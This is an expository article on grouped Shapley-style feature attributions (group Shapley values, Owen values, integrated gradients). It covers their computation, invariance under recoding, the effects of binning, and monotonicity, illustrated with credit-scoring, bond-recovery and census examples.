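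Adding up single-feature credits was already established in 2021, and Aas, Jullum and Løland had used it in 2019. Game theorists had studied values for groups for decades, but mostly to divide a payoff among individual players or to compare one group with individuals. Jullum and colleagues proposed groupShapley, which explains predictions by comparing groups with other groups, and the same formula appeared independently in several other preprints. To test how much the choice of method mattered, Jullum and colleagues ran simulations in which they broke the theorem's conditions one at a time.

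They drew ten features from a Gaussian distribution in which every pair had the same correlation, set to 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. They grouped the features in two ways, either into three groups of four, four and two features or into five groups of two. The models were either linear or sums of cosines, and each type was tested without interactions, with interactions within groups and with interactions between groups. For two features *a* and *b*, the interaction was *ab* in the linear models and *ab* + *ab*² + *a*²*b* in the cosine models. After scaling each model's output to a standard deviation of 1, they computed the average absolute difference between a group's two credits over 100 test cases.

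The two credits differed mainly because of correlation between groups. In the linear models and in the cosine models without interactions between groups, the difference grew as the correlation rose, and was larger for the three groups than for the five pairs. Jullum and colleagues suggest that larger groups may make the summed credits more variable. In a further experiment, they fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied only the correlation between groups. The two credits stayed close when this correlation was low. Any increase widened the gap for the three groups, but only a strong correlation widened it for the five pairs.

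Interactions had a less consistent effect. Products of features from different groups did not increase the disagreement in the linear model. In the cosine model, interactions between groups produced a large disagreement even at zero correlation, and stronger correlation did not increase it.

The formulas do not support that last result. Every interaction in the cosine model involves only two features. If the features are independent, both calculations split each interaction equally between the two features or their groups, so the exact credits should agree at zero correlation. The reported gap probably comes from an implementation detail or from sampling error, since the researchers estimated each expected prediction from 1,000 random draws.

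Interactions among three or more features can make a group's Shapley value differ from the sum of its members' ordinary Shapley values, even when the features are independent. Suppose a model multiplies three independent features, each with an average of zero, and two of them form a group. Each feature's ordinary Shapley value is a third of the product, so the pair's values sum to two thirds of it, but the group's Shapley value is half. A model that uses late-payment counts and card use could easily contain such an interaction, because a decision tree creates one when it splits on both late-payment counts and then on card use.

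### Computing cost

Grouping also makes Shapley values feasible to compute when a model has many features. The Shapley formula has 2<sup>*M*−1</sup> terms for each of *M* features, while the group version has 2<sup>*G*−1</sup> terms for each of *G* groups. In an example from Jullum and colleagues, putting 50 features into five groups reduces the number of terms from about 563 trillion per feature to 16 per group.

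The Owen value lies between these extremes. Calculating it for a feature in a group of size *g* takes 2<sup>*G*−1</sup> × 2<sup>*g*−1</sup> terms, or 8,192 if the 50 features form five groups of ten. Analysts can reduce the computation further by nesting groups inside larger groups. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) does this with images, dividing credit among large regions, then among smaller regions within them, and finally among pixels. SHAP, a widely used software library, also computes Owen values through a hierarchy of features. If the hierarchy is a balanced tree, the time for the exact calculation grows with the square of the number of features instead of exponentially. Some authors call the nested version Winter values, according to SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0*.

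In one application, Jullum and colleagues sorted the 23 features of a car insurance model into three groups: personal information, track record and car information. This required four terms per group, compared with about 4.2 million per feature without grouping. For a 60-year-old doctor with three recent claims and a red sports car, personal information lowered the predicted probability of a claim, while track record and, to a lesser extent, the car raised it.

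The other application used measurements of 22,283 genes to predict inflammatory bowel disease. The researchers used published gene sets to reduce these to 50 groups, 23 of which contained genes that the fitted model used. Even with 23 groups, an exact calculation again needs about 4.2 million terms per group, so they approximated it from 5,000 combinations of groups.

The summed attribution saves no computation in principle, because it requires computing every single-feature credit first. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer it. But software for tree-based models can compute single-feature credits quickly, so the sum is often the most convenient option for users of those models. A group's summed credit also does not depend on how the analyst groups the other features.

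Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation*, summed the credits of related features to explain a hospital's model of recovery after a stroke. The model had 1,714 features and data on 1,534 patients. Ten features were scores for activities of daily living on admission, and the importance of daily living was spread across them. When the researchers added up the ten credits for each patient, the combined feature ranked second in importance, about as important as the leading stroke severity score. They did not have to retrain the model or run a new attribution.

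The rise in rank did not come from addition alone. Nohara and colleagues measure a feature's importance by the variance of its credit across patients. The variance of a sum of two credits is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi_i + \phi_j) = \mathrm{Var}(\phi_i) + \mathrm{Var}(\phi_j) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_i, \phi_j),$$

so features that tend to push predictions in the same direction are more important together than the sum of their separate importances. If they tend to push in opposite directions, the covariance is negative and the group can be less important than either feature alone.

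### Choosing by the purpose of the explanation

Naudot and colleagues compare the calculations on a fraud detection example published in August 2026. A simple classifier, built on synthetic data, predicts types of fraud from five signals: transaction amount, an odd hour, location mismatch, a foreign IP address and use of a VPN (a service that hides the user's location). For account takeover, in which someone else gains control of a customer's account, the last three signals form one block because they all describe a suspicious login environment.

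Ordinary Shapley values treat the five signals as separate contributors. Naudot and colleagues recommend them for finding which signals the model is most sensitive to. The Owen value divides the credit among the groups and then within the login block, which suits an explanation that should show both the individual signals and which of them belong to the same body of evidence. The group Shapley value shows how much the login environment contributes as a whole, but not whether the VPN or the foreign address mattered more.

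The Owen values of the three login signals add up to the block's credit, so an analyst can report the block first and break it down on request without changing any totals. The signals' ordinary Shapley values may not add up to the block's group Shapley value, so an investigator who sees the three signals separately and a manager who sees only the block might see different totals.

Naudot and colleagues also calculate an index that measures how much the prediction changes, on average, as the number of known signals grows, regardless of which signals they are. It shows that the evidence for account takeover is strongest only when enough signals occur together. The index is useful for deciding how much evidence a system should require, but it cannot be used to choose which signals to list in an explanation.

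The example uses made-up data, and nobody tested whether investigators made better decisions with one explanation than with another. It shows that the choice of calculation changes the credits, but the argument for using the login block depends on what its signals mean. Naudot and colleagues therefore advise treating features as one unit only if the group has a real semantic or operational basis.

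The Owen value satisfies the Shapley axioms of efficiency and null player, but Naudot and colleagues prove that it violates the symmetry axiom for features in different groups. Their counterexample has three features and a value function that equals 1 when at least two of them are known and 0 otherwise. The features are interchangeable, so the Shapley value gives each a third. If two of them form a group, the Owen value gives those two half each and the third feature zero. The third feature adds nothing when it comes before the pair, because one known feature leaves the value at 0, and nothing when it comes after, because the pair has already raised the value to 1.

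For example, a lender's model might flag applicants who show any two of three equally serious warning signs. The explanation could then give one sign no credit because the other two are grouped together. The group Shapley value also gives the pair all the credit, although it formally satisfies symmetry because its players are the groups. The Owen value still gives equal credit to interchangeable features within a group.

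However, symmetry across groups is not always desirable. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) uses the Owen value to explain forecasts of electricity demand. It treats past demand as one group, with the same standing as the other inputs, and then divides the group's credit among the seven previous days. If each day were a separate player, past demand would have seven places in the order instead of one.

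Some work outside the explanation of single predictions also relies on totals agreeing across levels. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) uses the Owen value to break down a difference in average outcomes. It proves that the credits of the individual covariates add up to the credit of the covariates as a whole, a property it calls two-level coherence.

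### Testing group credits in bond recovery

Group credits are estimates, so a large value may depend on a small or unusual sample. In *Group Shapley with Robust Significance Testing*, Wang, Chen and Giudici (2025) developed a significance test for group credits and applied it to the recovery rates of defaulted bonds. The recovery rate is a bond's price seven days after default divided by its face value. They used 2,094 observations on 1,638 bonds from 576 firms between 1996 and 2023. The recovery rate averaged 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.33.

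The researchers used earlier studies of credit recovery to sort 98 features into 16 subgroups and then into five groups (bond characteristics, firm fundamentals, industry, market variables and the wider economy). They trained a model made of many decision trees and calculated the credit for each feature, subgroup and group.

The test's null hypothesis is that a group's average credit over the sample is zero. An analyst can test this for the group's combined credit, or test jointly whether every feature's average credit is zero. The test statistic compares the size of the average credits with their variability, and an extra term helps detect cases where only a few averages differ from zero. Unlike the standard Wald test, this test does not require inverting a covariance matrix, which is impossible when there are more credits than observations.

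In simulations with 10,000 runs per setting, the researchers varied the sample size, the number of credits, the correlation and the shape of the distribution. A test at the 5% level should reject a true null hypothesis 5% of the time. The researchers' test did so in 4.8% to 5.9% of runs, compared with 5.9% to 7.8% for an established alternative. It was also better at detecting a few non-zero averages among many zeros. With 20 normally distributed credits and 50 observations, it detected them in 61% of runs, compared with about 40% for competing tests.

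When applied to bonds, the method ranked market variables as the most influential of the five groups, followed by bond characteristics and the wider economy. Firm fundamentals and industry contributed little. Among the 16 subgroups, the method gave the most credit to market-wide distance to default, a measure of how far firms are from being unable to pay their debts. Subgroups with more credit were not always more statistically significant. For example, short-term default probabilities of individual companies ranked eighth but had low significance.

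The simulations support the test as a test of averages, but a group can be important even if its average credit is zero. In a linear model, for example, a feature's marginal credits average exactly zero over the reference data, however large its weight, because its deviations from the average cancel out. A group that strongly raises some predictions and lowers others could fail the test for the same reason. Wang and colleagues observed something similar with firm fundamentals, whose credits were widely and symmetrically spread. The group's combined credit would have been insignificant, so they preferred the joint test. But the joint test also uses averages of signed credits, so it has the same weakness.

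The credits are also probably not group Shapley values as defined above. The study's formula sums over sets of single features outside the group, and its weights do not sum to 1. In the three-feature example, it would give late payment 7.5 points instead of 22.5. For the bond data, the researchers used their own tree algorithm, which combines a group's features into a weighted sum, with weights based on each feature's individual credit. The ranking of the groups may therefore depend on this algorithm as well as on the model.

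Wang and colleagues also report that grouping spread credit more evenly. The Gini index, which is zero when all shares are equal, fell from 0.70 for single features to 0.54 for the subgroups and 0.38 for the five groups. They take this as a sign that grouped credits are more meaningful, but merging many small shares into a few large ones tends to even them out regardless of what the features mean.

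The results from the two levels of grouping are harder to reconcile than the study suggests. Share-price features and companies' medium-term default probabilities ranked second and third among the 16 subgroups. Both subgroups belong to the firm fundamentals group, which contributed little when the study used only five groups. Opposing effects within the larger group may have cancelled out, or the tree algorithm may have combined the features differently at each level.

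## Groups implied by different ways of recording the same facts

A lender can count late payments of under three months in one column and longer ones in another, or it can store the total in one column and the longer ones in the other. Either pair of numbers can be calculated from the other, so both files contain the same facts about every applicant. Chen and colleagues argue in *Why Groups Matter* that an explanation should therefore give payment history the same credit in both. Any difference would come from the lender's bookkeeping, since the applicant and the predictions are the same.

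The argument extends a familiar requirement for single features, that an explanation should not change when a lender converts income from dollars to another currency. Baseline Shapley values and integrated gradients both meet this requirement. But it covers only rescaling one column at a time, so it does not apply to a total of late payments, which combines two columns.

### Totals and parts

Let *x*<sub>1</sub> be the number of late payments under three months and *x*<sub>2</sub> the number over three months. The other recording is

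$$\begin{bmatrix}\tilde x_1\\ \tilde x_2\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}x_1\\ x_2\end{bmatrix},$$

where $\tilde x_1$ is the total and $\tilde x_2$ is again the number over three months. More generally, a change of recording *h* replaces the values $x_B$ of a group *B* with $Ax_B+b$, for a fixed vector *b* and an invertible matrix *A*, and leaves all other features alone. Because *A* is invertible, the old values can be recovered from the new ones. A model for the new columns can convert them back and then apply the old model *f*, so it makes the same predictions. Group affine scale invariance is the requirement that the group's credit, written Φ<sub>*B*</sub>, also stays the same:

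$$\Phi_B(x,\,x',\,f)=\Phi_B\bigl(h(x),\,h(x'),\,f\circ h^{-1}\bigr).$$

Chen and colleagues test this on the model

$$f(x)=\sigma(x_1+2x_2+x_3-10),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where *x*<sub>3</sub> is a feature outside payment history. The function σ is close to 0 when its argument is well below zero and close to 1 when it is well above. In the new columns, the same model is $\sigma(\tilde x_1+\tilde x_2+x_3-10)$. Take an applicant with no short delays, 20 long ones and *x*<sub>3</sub> = 20, and a baseline of zero for every feature. The applicant is (0, 20, 20) in the first recording and (20, 20, 20) in the second. (The paper prints the first point as (0, 40, 20), which does not correspond to the second.) The prediction rises from almost 0 to almost 1, so there is about 1 point of credit to divide.

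In the first recording, the short count equals its baseline and gets nothing. The long count adds 40 inside σ and *x*<sub>3</sub> adds 20. Either is enough to overcome the −10, so whichever comes first in an ordering gets the whole point, and each has a Shapley value of 1/2. In the second recording, the total, the long count and *x*<sub>3</sub> each add 20, and any one of them is enough. Each gets 1/3, so payment history gets 2/3.

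| Credit for payment history | Short and long counts | Total and long count |
|---|---|---|
| Summed Shapley values | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Integrated gradients, summed | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Group Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The rise from 1/2 to 2/3 is the same as the one caused by an exact copy. All of this applicant's late payments are long, so the file effectively contains the same number twice, as the total and as the long count. The second recording also makes the model evaluate an impossible case. When only the long count is known, the total stays at its baseline of zero, which describes a person with 20 long delays and no late payments.

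Integrated gradients pass the test even though they also credit single columns first. The late-payment columns contribute 40 of the 60 units added inside σ in either recording. This holds in general because an affine change turns the straight line from the baseline to the applicant into another straight line. At matching points on the two lines, the model has the same slope in every feature outside the group, so the credits of those features stay the same. All credits add up to the same difference in either recording, so the group's total also stays the same.

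Integrated gradients and the group Shapley value are thus both consistent, but the first gives 2/3 and the second gives 1/2. Invariance rules out summed Shapley values here, but it is not enough to choose between the other two.

### Why the group Shapley value stays the same

Let *q* be any invertible change within groups, and let *z<sub>T</sub>* be the input in which the groups in *T* have the applicant's values and all other groups have baseline values. Every group comes entirely from one source or the other, so the same mixture in the new recording is *q*(*z<sub>T</sub>*), and its value is

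$$\tilde v(T)=(f\circ q^{-1})\bigl(q(z_T)\bigr)=f(z_T)=v(T).$$

Every coalition keeps its value, so every group keeps its credit. Nothing in the proof requires *q* to be affine.

The proof fails for single columns because treating them separately allows applicant and baseline values to be mixed within a group. For example, combining the applicant's total of 20 with the baseline count of zero long delays describes someone with 20 short delays. The first recording never produces that case because this applicant has no short delays.

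The same reasoning covers a marginal value function, which averages over many baselines. For the conditional value function, Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, proved a similar result for smooth changes with smooth inverses. Their variables may be vectors, so one variable can stand for a whole group of columns. They also note that a model trained on the new columns usually differs from the old model rewritten for those columns, because training methods are sensitive to how the data is recorded. If a lender retrains after reorganising its columns, the credit for payment history may therefore change even with grouping.

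Grouping also does not determine how credit is divided inside the group. The Owen value gives the group 1/2 in both recordings, but in the first the short count gets 0 and the long count gets 1/2, while in the second the total and the long count get 1/4 each.

### Ratios

Financial models often use ratios in place of raw amounts. In a bankruptcy model, for example, retained earnings divided by total assets may replace retained earnings. As long as assets are not zero, the amount can be recovered by multiplying the ratio by assets. Chen and colleagues define a second requirement for such changes, group linear fractional invariance, and use this model as an example:

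$$f=\sigma(-10+3x_1+4x_2+5x_3).$$

Here *x*<sub>1</sub> is total assets, *x*<sub>2</sub> is retained earnings and *x*<sub>3</sub> is sales. If the ratio $r=x_2/x_1$ replaces retained earnings as a column, the same model is $\sigma(-10+3x_1+4x_1r+5x_3)$. All three amounts are 5 for the company, so its ratio is 1. The summed Shapley credit for assets and retained earnings is 0.66 with the amounts and 0.50 with the ratio. Integrated gradients give 0.58 and 0.49.

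Summed Shapley credit falls because retained earnings of 5 raise the prediction by themselves, whereas a ratio of 1 has no effect while assets are at their baseline of zero. Integrated gradients change because a straight path in the ratio version is curved in terms of the original features. Halfway along that path, assets are 2.5 and the ratio is 0.5, so retained earnings are 1.25, compared with 2.5 halfway along the original path.

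The example is flawed, however, because its baseline has zero assets and zero retained earnings, which makes the baseline ratio 0/0, or undefined. The published figures match a baseline ratio of zero. If the baseline ratio were 1, like the company's own, integrated gradients would give 0.58 in both versions. The group Shapley value is about 0.50 whatever the baseline ratio, because the model multiplies that ratio by the baseline's zero assets.

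If the baseline has assets of 1 and no retained earnings or sales, its ratio is defined and equals zero. Summed Shapley credit is then 0.66 with amounts and 0.51 with the ratio, and summed credit from integrated gradients is 0.56 and 0.46. The group Shapley value is again 0.50 in both versions. So the objection to the two summed methods does not depend on the ratio being undefined, although the size of the gap depends on the baseline.

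### Which features the argument puts together

Chen and colleagues advise grouping features that describe the same characteristic in the same unit, such as several counts of late payments or of credit inquiries, if there is more than one reasonable way to record them. A late-payment count and yearly income have different units, so nobody needs to consider their sum. Chen and colleagues also advise grouping a ratio with the quantities used to calculate it. In the lender's file, this would put the debt ratio with monthly income, as they do when they group the columns of Give Me Some Credit.

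A shared unit is not enough to justify grouping features. The number of late payments and the number of dependants are both counts, but their total is meaningless to a lender. The more important condition is that the features describe the same characteristic, and invariance cannot establish that. Mathematically, any two numeric columns can be replaced with their sum and one of them. If every such change counted as a reasonable recording, the only safe grouping would be a single group of all features, which would receive the entire difference and explain nothing. The invariance argument shows only that once a lender accepts two recordings as equivalent, it should not use a method whose answer depends on which one it stored.

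The advice on ratios can also produce groups that are too broad. If a bankruptcy model uses total assets and the ratios of earnings, debt and sales to total assets, all four features go in one group. In lending, grouping income with the debt ratio would merge low income and high obligations, which the federal sample notice lists separately. The lender could use the Owen value to separate them again, but the split depends on whether the file contains debts or the debt ratio.

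### One category in several columns

The case for grouping is clearer when several columns store a single category, because the original variable defines the group. In the earlier example of the "smoker" and "non-smoker" columns, Hwang and colleagues point out that an explanation may also give a lot of credit to "smoker" being 0 and little to "non-smoker" being 1, although both mean that the person doesn't smoke.

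Under a conditional value function, the two columns behave as exact copies. Suppose learning that a patient does not smoke lowers the predicted risk of lung cancer by 6 percentage points, learning the patient's age lowers it by 3, and learning both lowers it by 7. If smoking is recorded in one column, its Shapley value is −5 and age's is −2. If smoking is recorded in two columns, each has a value of −2.67, for a total of −5.33, and age's value is −1.67. Treating the two columns as one player restores the values to −5 for smoking and −2 for age.

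When a category has three or more possible values, its columns are imperfect copies of each other, because a 1 identifies the category but a 0 only rules out one value. For a model with one category and one other feature, Amoukou and colleagues prove that crediting the columns jointly still restores the original result. Knowing all the columns is the same as knowing the category, so every coalition has the same value as before the encoding, and both credits are unchanged. If the columns are credited separately, the sum of their credits generally differs from the category's original credit. Because the total credit is fixed, any such difference also changes the credit of the other features.

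When a model has several categorical features, a single calculation needs to treat each feature's columns as a group. Amoukou and colleagues' formula for joint credit treats one set of columns as a player and leaves every other column separate. If an analyst applied it to one categorical feature at a time, the others would still be split into columns, and the resulting credits might not add up to the prediction minus the reference.

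Amoukou and colleagues tested how much the choice of encoding matters, using a model with three numeric features and a category with three equally likely values. Each value had its own set of weights for the numeric features. They encoded the category either with one column per value or with one column fewer, since the last value follows from the others. For one observation, the category's summed credit changed sign between the two encodings, and its sign often differed from that of the true credit. The relative errors were large for almost all of 1,000 new observations. This is a severe test, because the category changes the effect of every other feature. The relative error also divides by the true credit, so it becomes very large when that credit is close to zero.

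The effect was smaller on census data. A random forest trained on four categorical variables (marital status, type of employer, race and education) predicted income with 86% accuracy. Education appeared important when the credits of its columns were summed, but unimportant when joint credit was calculated. Across 5,000 people, though, the ranking of the variables changed in only 10% of cases. *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün, 2021), an earlier version of the work, specifies that these credits came from SHAP's standard algorithm for trees. Both versions criticise that algorithm as inaccurate when features are dependent, so the 10% is a rough figure.

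Other researchers also recommend giving each categorical feature a single credit. Jullum and colleagues suggest putting all the columns that encode a categorical feature in one group, because users want to know the original feature's credit. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) treats encoded categories as a natural use for values that respect a grouping, such as the Owen value.

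Keeping the columns together also prevents marginal and baseline value functions from producing people who are both smokers and non-smokers, or neither. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) adapts a fast algorithm for decision trees so that all columns of a category switch from the reference to the applicant at once. A path through a tree then contributes nothing if it requires one of the category's columns to come from the applicant and another from the reference. The method also works when a neural network has turned each category into a list of learned numbers. Separate credits for those numbers would be useless because they have no meaning individually.

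A simpler solution is to treat the encoding as part of the model. The explanation method changes the original category, and the software then converts it into columns before making a prediction. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this design so that its results refer to features such as race and occupation. The design gives the same credits as grouping, because all of a category's columns change together. But it requires a general-purpose explanation method, which can be slower than one built for a particular type of model.

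### Binning loses information

All these results require that the original values can be recovered. Binning replaces a number with the range it falls in, so the exact value is lost. Someone recorded as aged 30 to 39 could be 31 or 38. If the bins occupy several columns, grouping those columns gives one credit for the age range, but it cannot restore the credit for exact age.

Hwang and colleagues measured the effect on US census data. For one person, age had a credit of 0.99 and ranked first among the reasons for the predicted income. They then divided age into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each person's age with the median for its range. The credit fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth, although the model and the explanation method were the same. They attribute the drop to the wide ranges, which can make an unusual value typical. For example, an age of 30 may be unusual among a lender's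 applicants even though most of them are under 50.

In other experiments, a new model was trained for each way of binning age. Age's rank shifted by as many as 20 places for some people, and where it had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places. The income dataset has only eight features, so a shift of 20 places is possible only if the ranking counts encoded columns separately. Grouping each feature's columns would limit the shift to seven places but would not prevent the change in age's own credit.

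Merging categories also loses information, since the label "White or Black" does not show which applies. When Hwang and colleagues merged these two categories in data on public health insurance, the importance of race fell almost to zero. They suspect that being White was a strong signal by itself and that merging diluted it. In the income data, race also received much less credit on average in models that distinguished only between Asian people and everyone else. Hwang and colleagues calculated race's credit by adding up the credit for each of its columns, so part of the change between retrained models may come from having fewer columns.

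They also searched for age ranges that would make age look unimportant, to show how a company might hide its use of a protected characteristic from an auditor. This worked without retraining the model, but when there were few ranges, the credits sometimes added up to a different outcome from the one the model originally predicted. With two ranges in the income data, the credits matched the predicted outcome for only 88.6% of people.

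Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, shows more precisely what happens when the model is fixed. Let *q* replace age with the midpoint of its range, and let *R* be the past cases that supply missing values. The marginal Shapley credits then satisfy

$$\phi(f\circ q,\;x,\;R)=\phi\bigl(f,\;q(x),\;q(R)\bigr).$$

Binning ages before they reach the model is therefore the same as explaining the original model for a person with a rounded age, compared with people whose ages are also rounded. With three ranges of equal width, everyone under about 41 becomes 29.2 years old. In the proof for groups, the model converted the new values back to the original ones before using them. Binned ages can't be converted back, so the explanation describes a different input.

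Patel applied this to 120 people in a census dataset, using a random forest and ranges of different widths. Rerunning the explanation with a new random seed also changes the credits slightly. The typical change in age's credit was 2.4 to 59 times as large as that variation, and it was largest with three ranges of equal width. Yet the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, and the three most important features typically stayed the same.

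The stable rankings are compatible with the shifts of 20 places because the studies measured different things. Patel kept the model fixed, gave each category a single credit, and reported typical changes, whereas the shifts of 20 places were an extreme among retrained models. Even in Patel's study, recording age in the three ranges of equal width moved it by at least one place for 80% of people. A list of the top three reasons would usually have stayed the same, but a statement of how much age contributed would usually have changed.

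## Groups implied by how the prediction should respond

If one more late payment raises an applicant's predicted risk, an explanation should not then give payment history less credit than before. Chen and colleagues use this as a second argument for crediting late payments jointly. It concerns two payment histories, one clearly worse than the other, whereas their invariance argument concerned two records of the same facts.

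### Monotone models and monotone credits

A model is individually monotone in feature *i* if raising that feature, with all others fixed, never lowers the prediction:

$$f(x_i,\,x_{\text{rest}})\le f(x_i+c,\,x_{\text{rest}})\quad\text{for every } c>0.$$

Strong pairwise monotonicity compares two features. It holds for *i* over *j* if an increase in *i* always raises the prediction at least as much as the same increase in *j*:

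$$f(x_i,\,x_j+c,\,x_{\text{rest}})\le f(x_i+c,\,x_j,\,x_{\text{rest}}).$$

A lender would expect a 90-day delay to count against a borrower more than a 30-day one, whatever else is in the file, so late payments need the strong version of this requirement. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen, 2023) also describes a weak version, which compares the features only where their values are equal. For example, a science programme may value a higher maths score more than a higher verbal score when a candidate is equally good at both, but still prefer a higher verbal score from someone who is strong only in maths.

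These are properties of models, and the matching requirement for explanations is demand monotonicity. If a model is individually monotone in a feature, the feature's credit must not fall when its value rises and everything else, including the baseline, stays the same. The name comes from cost-sharing theory, where a feature's value corresponds to the amount of a service that a player demands.

Baseline Shapley values satisfy demand monotonicity, but integrated gradients do not. Chen repeats a standard counterexample, *f* = *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>/(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>) with a baseline of zero. If *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1 and *x*<sub>1</sub> rises from 1 to 3, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The Shapley credit of *x*<sub>1</sub> rises from 0.25 to 0.375, but its integrated gradient falls from 0.25 to 0.19. It falls because the straight line from the baseline to the new point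 runs through a region where the output depends less on *x*<sub>1</sub>.

Chen and colleagues extend the requirement to groups. If *i* belongs to group *G* and the model is individually monotone in *i*, then

$$\Phi_G\bigl((x_i+c,\,x_{\text{rest}}),\,x',\,f\bigr)\ge\Phi_G(x,\,x',\,f).$$

Their pairwise version requires that if *i* and *j* are both in *G* and *i* is more serious, adding *c* to *i* must give the group at least as much credit as adding *c* to *j*. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) had already listed demand monotonicity for groups among its axioms.

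The group Shapley value satisfies both requirements. A group's credit is a weighted average of *v*(*Q<sub>T</sub>* ∪ *G*) − *v*(*Q<sub>T</sub>*), where *Q<sub>T</sub>* contains the features of the groups that became known earlier. Changing the applicant's *x<sub>i</sub>* doesn't affect the second term, because all of *G* is at its baseline there. In the first term, all of *G* has the applicant's values, so the old and new inputs differ only in *x<sub>i</sub>*, and by monotonicity the new prediction is at least as high. Each difference therefore stays the same or rises, and so does their weighted average. The pairwise proof is the same, except that the two inputs differ in *x<sub>i</sub>* and *x<sub>j</sub>*.

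### One more late payment

Credits of single features can break the rule when an analyst adds them up. Chen and colleagues show this with the model

$$f(x)=\sigma(-10+10x_1+10x_2-10x_3)$$

and a baseline of zero. They describe a group made up of the number of late payments (*x*<sub>1</sub>) and the amount overdue (*x*<sub>2</sub>), with an external credit score (*x*<sub>3</sub>) outside it. The score lowers the predicted risk. The applicant moves from (2, 2, 2) to (4, 2, 2), so only the number of late payments changes. To the nearest whole number, the eight coalition values are as follows.

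| Known features | Value at (2, 2, 2) | Value at (4, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> | 1 | 1 |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> | 1 | 1 |
| *x*<sub>3</sub> | 0 | 0 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> | 1 | 1 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub> | 0 | 1 |
| *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub> | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

Only one value changes, because four late payments are enough to outweigh the credit score while the amount overdue is unknown, but two are not. This affects the group's total in only one of the six orders, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>. At (2, 2, 2), the number of late payments adds 1, the credit score subtracts 1, and the amount overdue adds 1, so the group receives 2. At (4, 2, 2), the credit score no longer subtracts anything, and the group receives 1. The summed Shapley credit therefore falls from 8/6, or 1.33, to 7/6, or 1.17 (the paper prints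 1.16).

The credit of *x*<sub>1</sub> alone rises from 2/3 to 5/6, as demand monotonicity requires. But the credit of *x*<sub>2</sub> falls from 2/3 to 1/3, because the larger number of late payments makes the amount overdue less necessary.

The group's integrated-gradients attribution falls further, from 2.00 to 1.50. For a model of this form, integrated gradients divide the change in the output in proportion to what each feature adds inside σ. At first, the late-payment features add 40 and the credit score subtracts 20, for a net 20, so the group gets 40/20 of the output change, which is about 1. After the increase, the late-payment features add 60 and the net is 40, so the group gets 60/40.

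The group Shapley value stays at about 1.00, rising by only 0.00002, because the predicted risk was already 99.995% and could barely increase. The credit score also receives no attribution in either case, although it outweighs the amount overdue when the number of late payments is unknown.

The reversal comes from an interaction with the feature outside the group. Writing *f*<sub>1</sub> for the model's slope in *x*<sub>1</sub>, Chen and colleagues derive how the summed credit responds to a small increase in *x*<sub>1</sub>. With the terms rearranged, the response is

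$$\tfrac23 f_1(x_1,x_2,x_3)+\tfrac13 f_1(x_1,x_2,x_3')+\tfrac16\bigl[f_1(x_1,x_2',x_3')-f_1(x_1,x_2',x_3)\bigr].$$

In a monotone model, only the bracket can be negative. It is zero if the effect of late payments does not depend on the credit score, and negative if, with the amount overdue at its baseline, a late payment has a larger effect at the applicant's credit score than at the baseline score.

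The sum of the Shapley values of a group's features can move in the wrong direction only if there is an interaction among at least three features. Without one, the sum equals the Shapley value of the group as a whole, which cannot fall.

### A debt that grows older

A payment that stays unpaid can leave the column for short delays and enter the column for long ones. The total number of late payments stays the same, but the record is worse. Chen and colleagues represent this with

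$$f(x)=\sigma(-10+5x_1+10x_2-10x_3),$$

where *x*<sub>1</sub> counts short delays and *x*<sub>2</sub> long ones. Three short delays become long, so the applicant moves from (3, 3, 2) to (0, 6, 2).

| Applicant | Summed Shapley values | Integrated gradients, summed | Group Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2) | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| (4, 2, 2), more late payments | 1.17 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| (3, 3, 2) | 1.25 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
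| (0, 6, 2), older debts | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The summed Shapley credit falls because six long delays outweigh *x*<sub>3</sub> by themselves, whereas three only balance it. The paper's definition excludes the boundary case (0, 6, 2), where the short delays equal their baseline of zero, but the reversal does not depend on this. If only two of the debts grow older, the applicant moves to (1, 5, 2), and the summed Shapley credit still falls from 1.25 to 1.00.

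### An applicant in Give Me Some Credit

Chen and colleagues also found a reversal in real data. They divided the ten features of Give Me Some Credit into six groups:

- the three late-payment counts
- card use
- the debt ratio and monthly income
- the number of open loans and credit lines, and the number of real-estate loans
- the number of dependants
- age

They trained a neural additive model, which adds up the outputs of small neural networks. They constrained it so that a longer delay always counts at least as much as a shorter one, and predicted risk never falls when income drops or the number of dependants rises. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, was about 85%, similar to other models of this dataset.

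The applicant is 30 years old and has four dependants, a monthly income between $2,500 and $5,000, and a card balance at 101% of the limit. The file shows two payments at least 90 days late, two 60 to 89 days late and five 30 to 59 days late. With a baseline of zero for every feature, three methods (baseline Shapley values, integrated gradients and the Owen value) all gave card use more credit than any other single feature. At the group level, all three gave payment history the most credit, and the Owen value gave it much more than the other two did.

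One of the shorter delays then passes 60 days, so the counts change from 2, 2, 5 to 2, 3, 4. All three methods gave more credit to the middle count and less to the count of the shortest delays. Chen and colleagues found that the total late-payment credit fell for baseline Shapley values and integrated gradients, but not for the Owen value.

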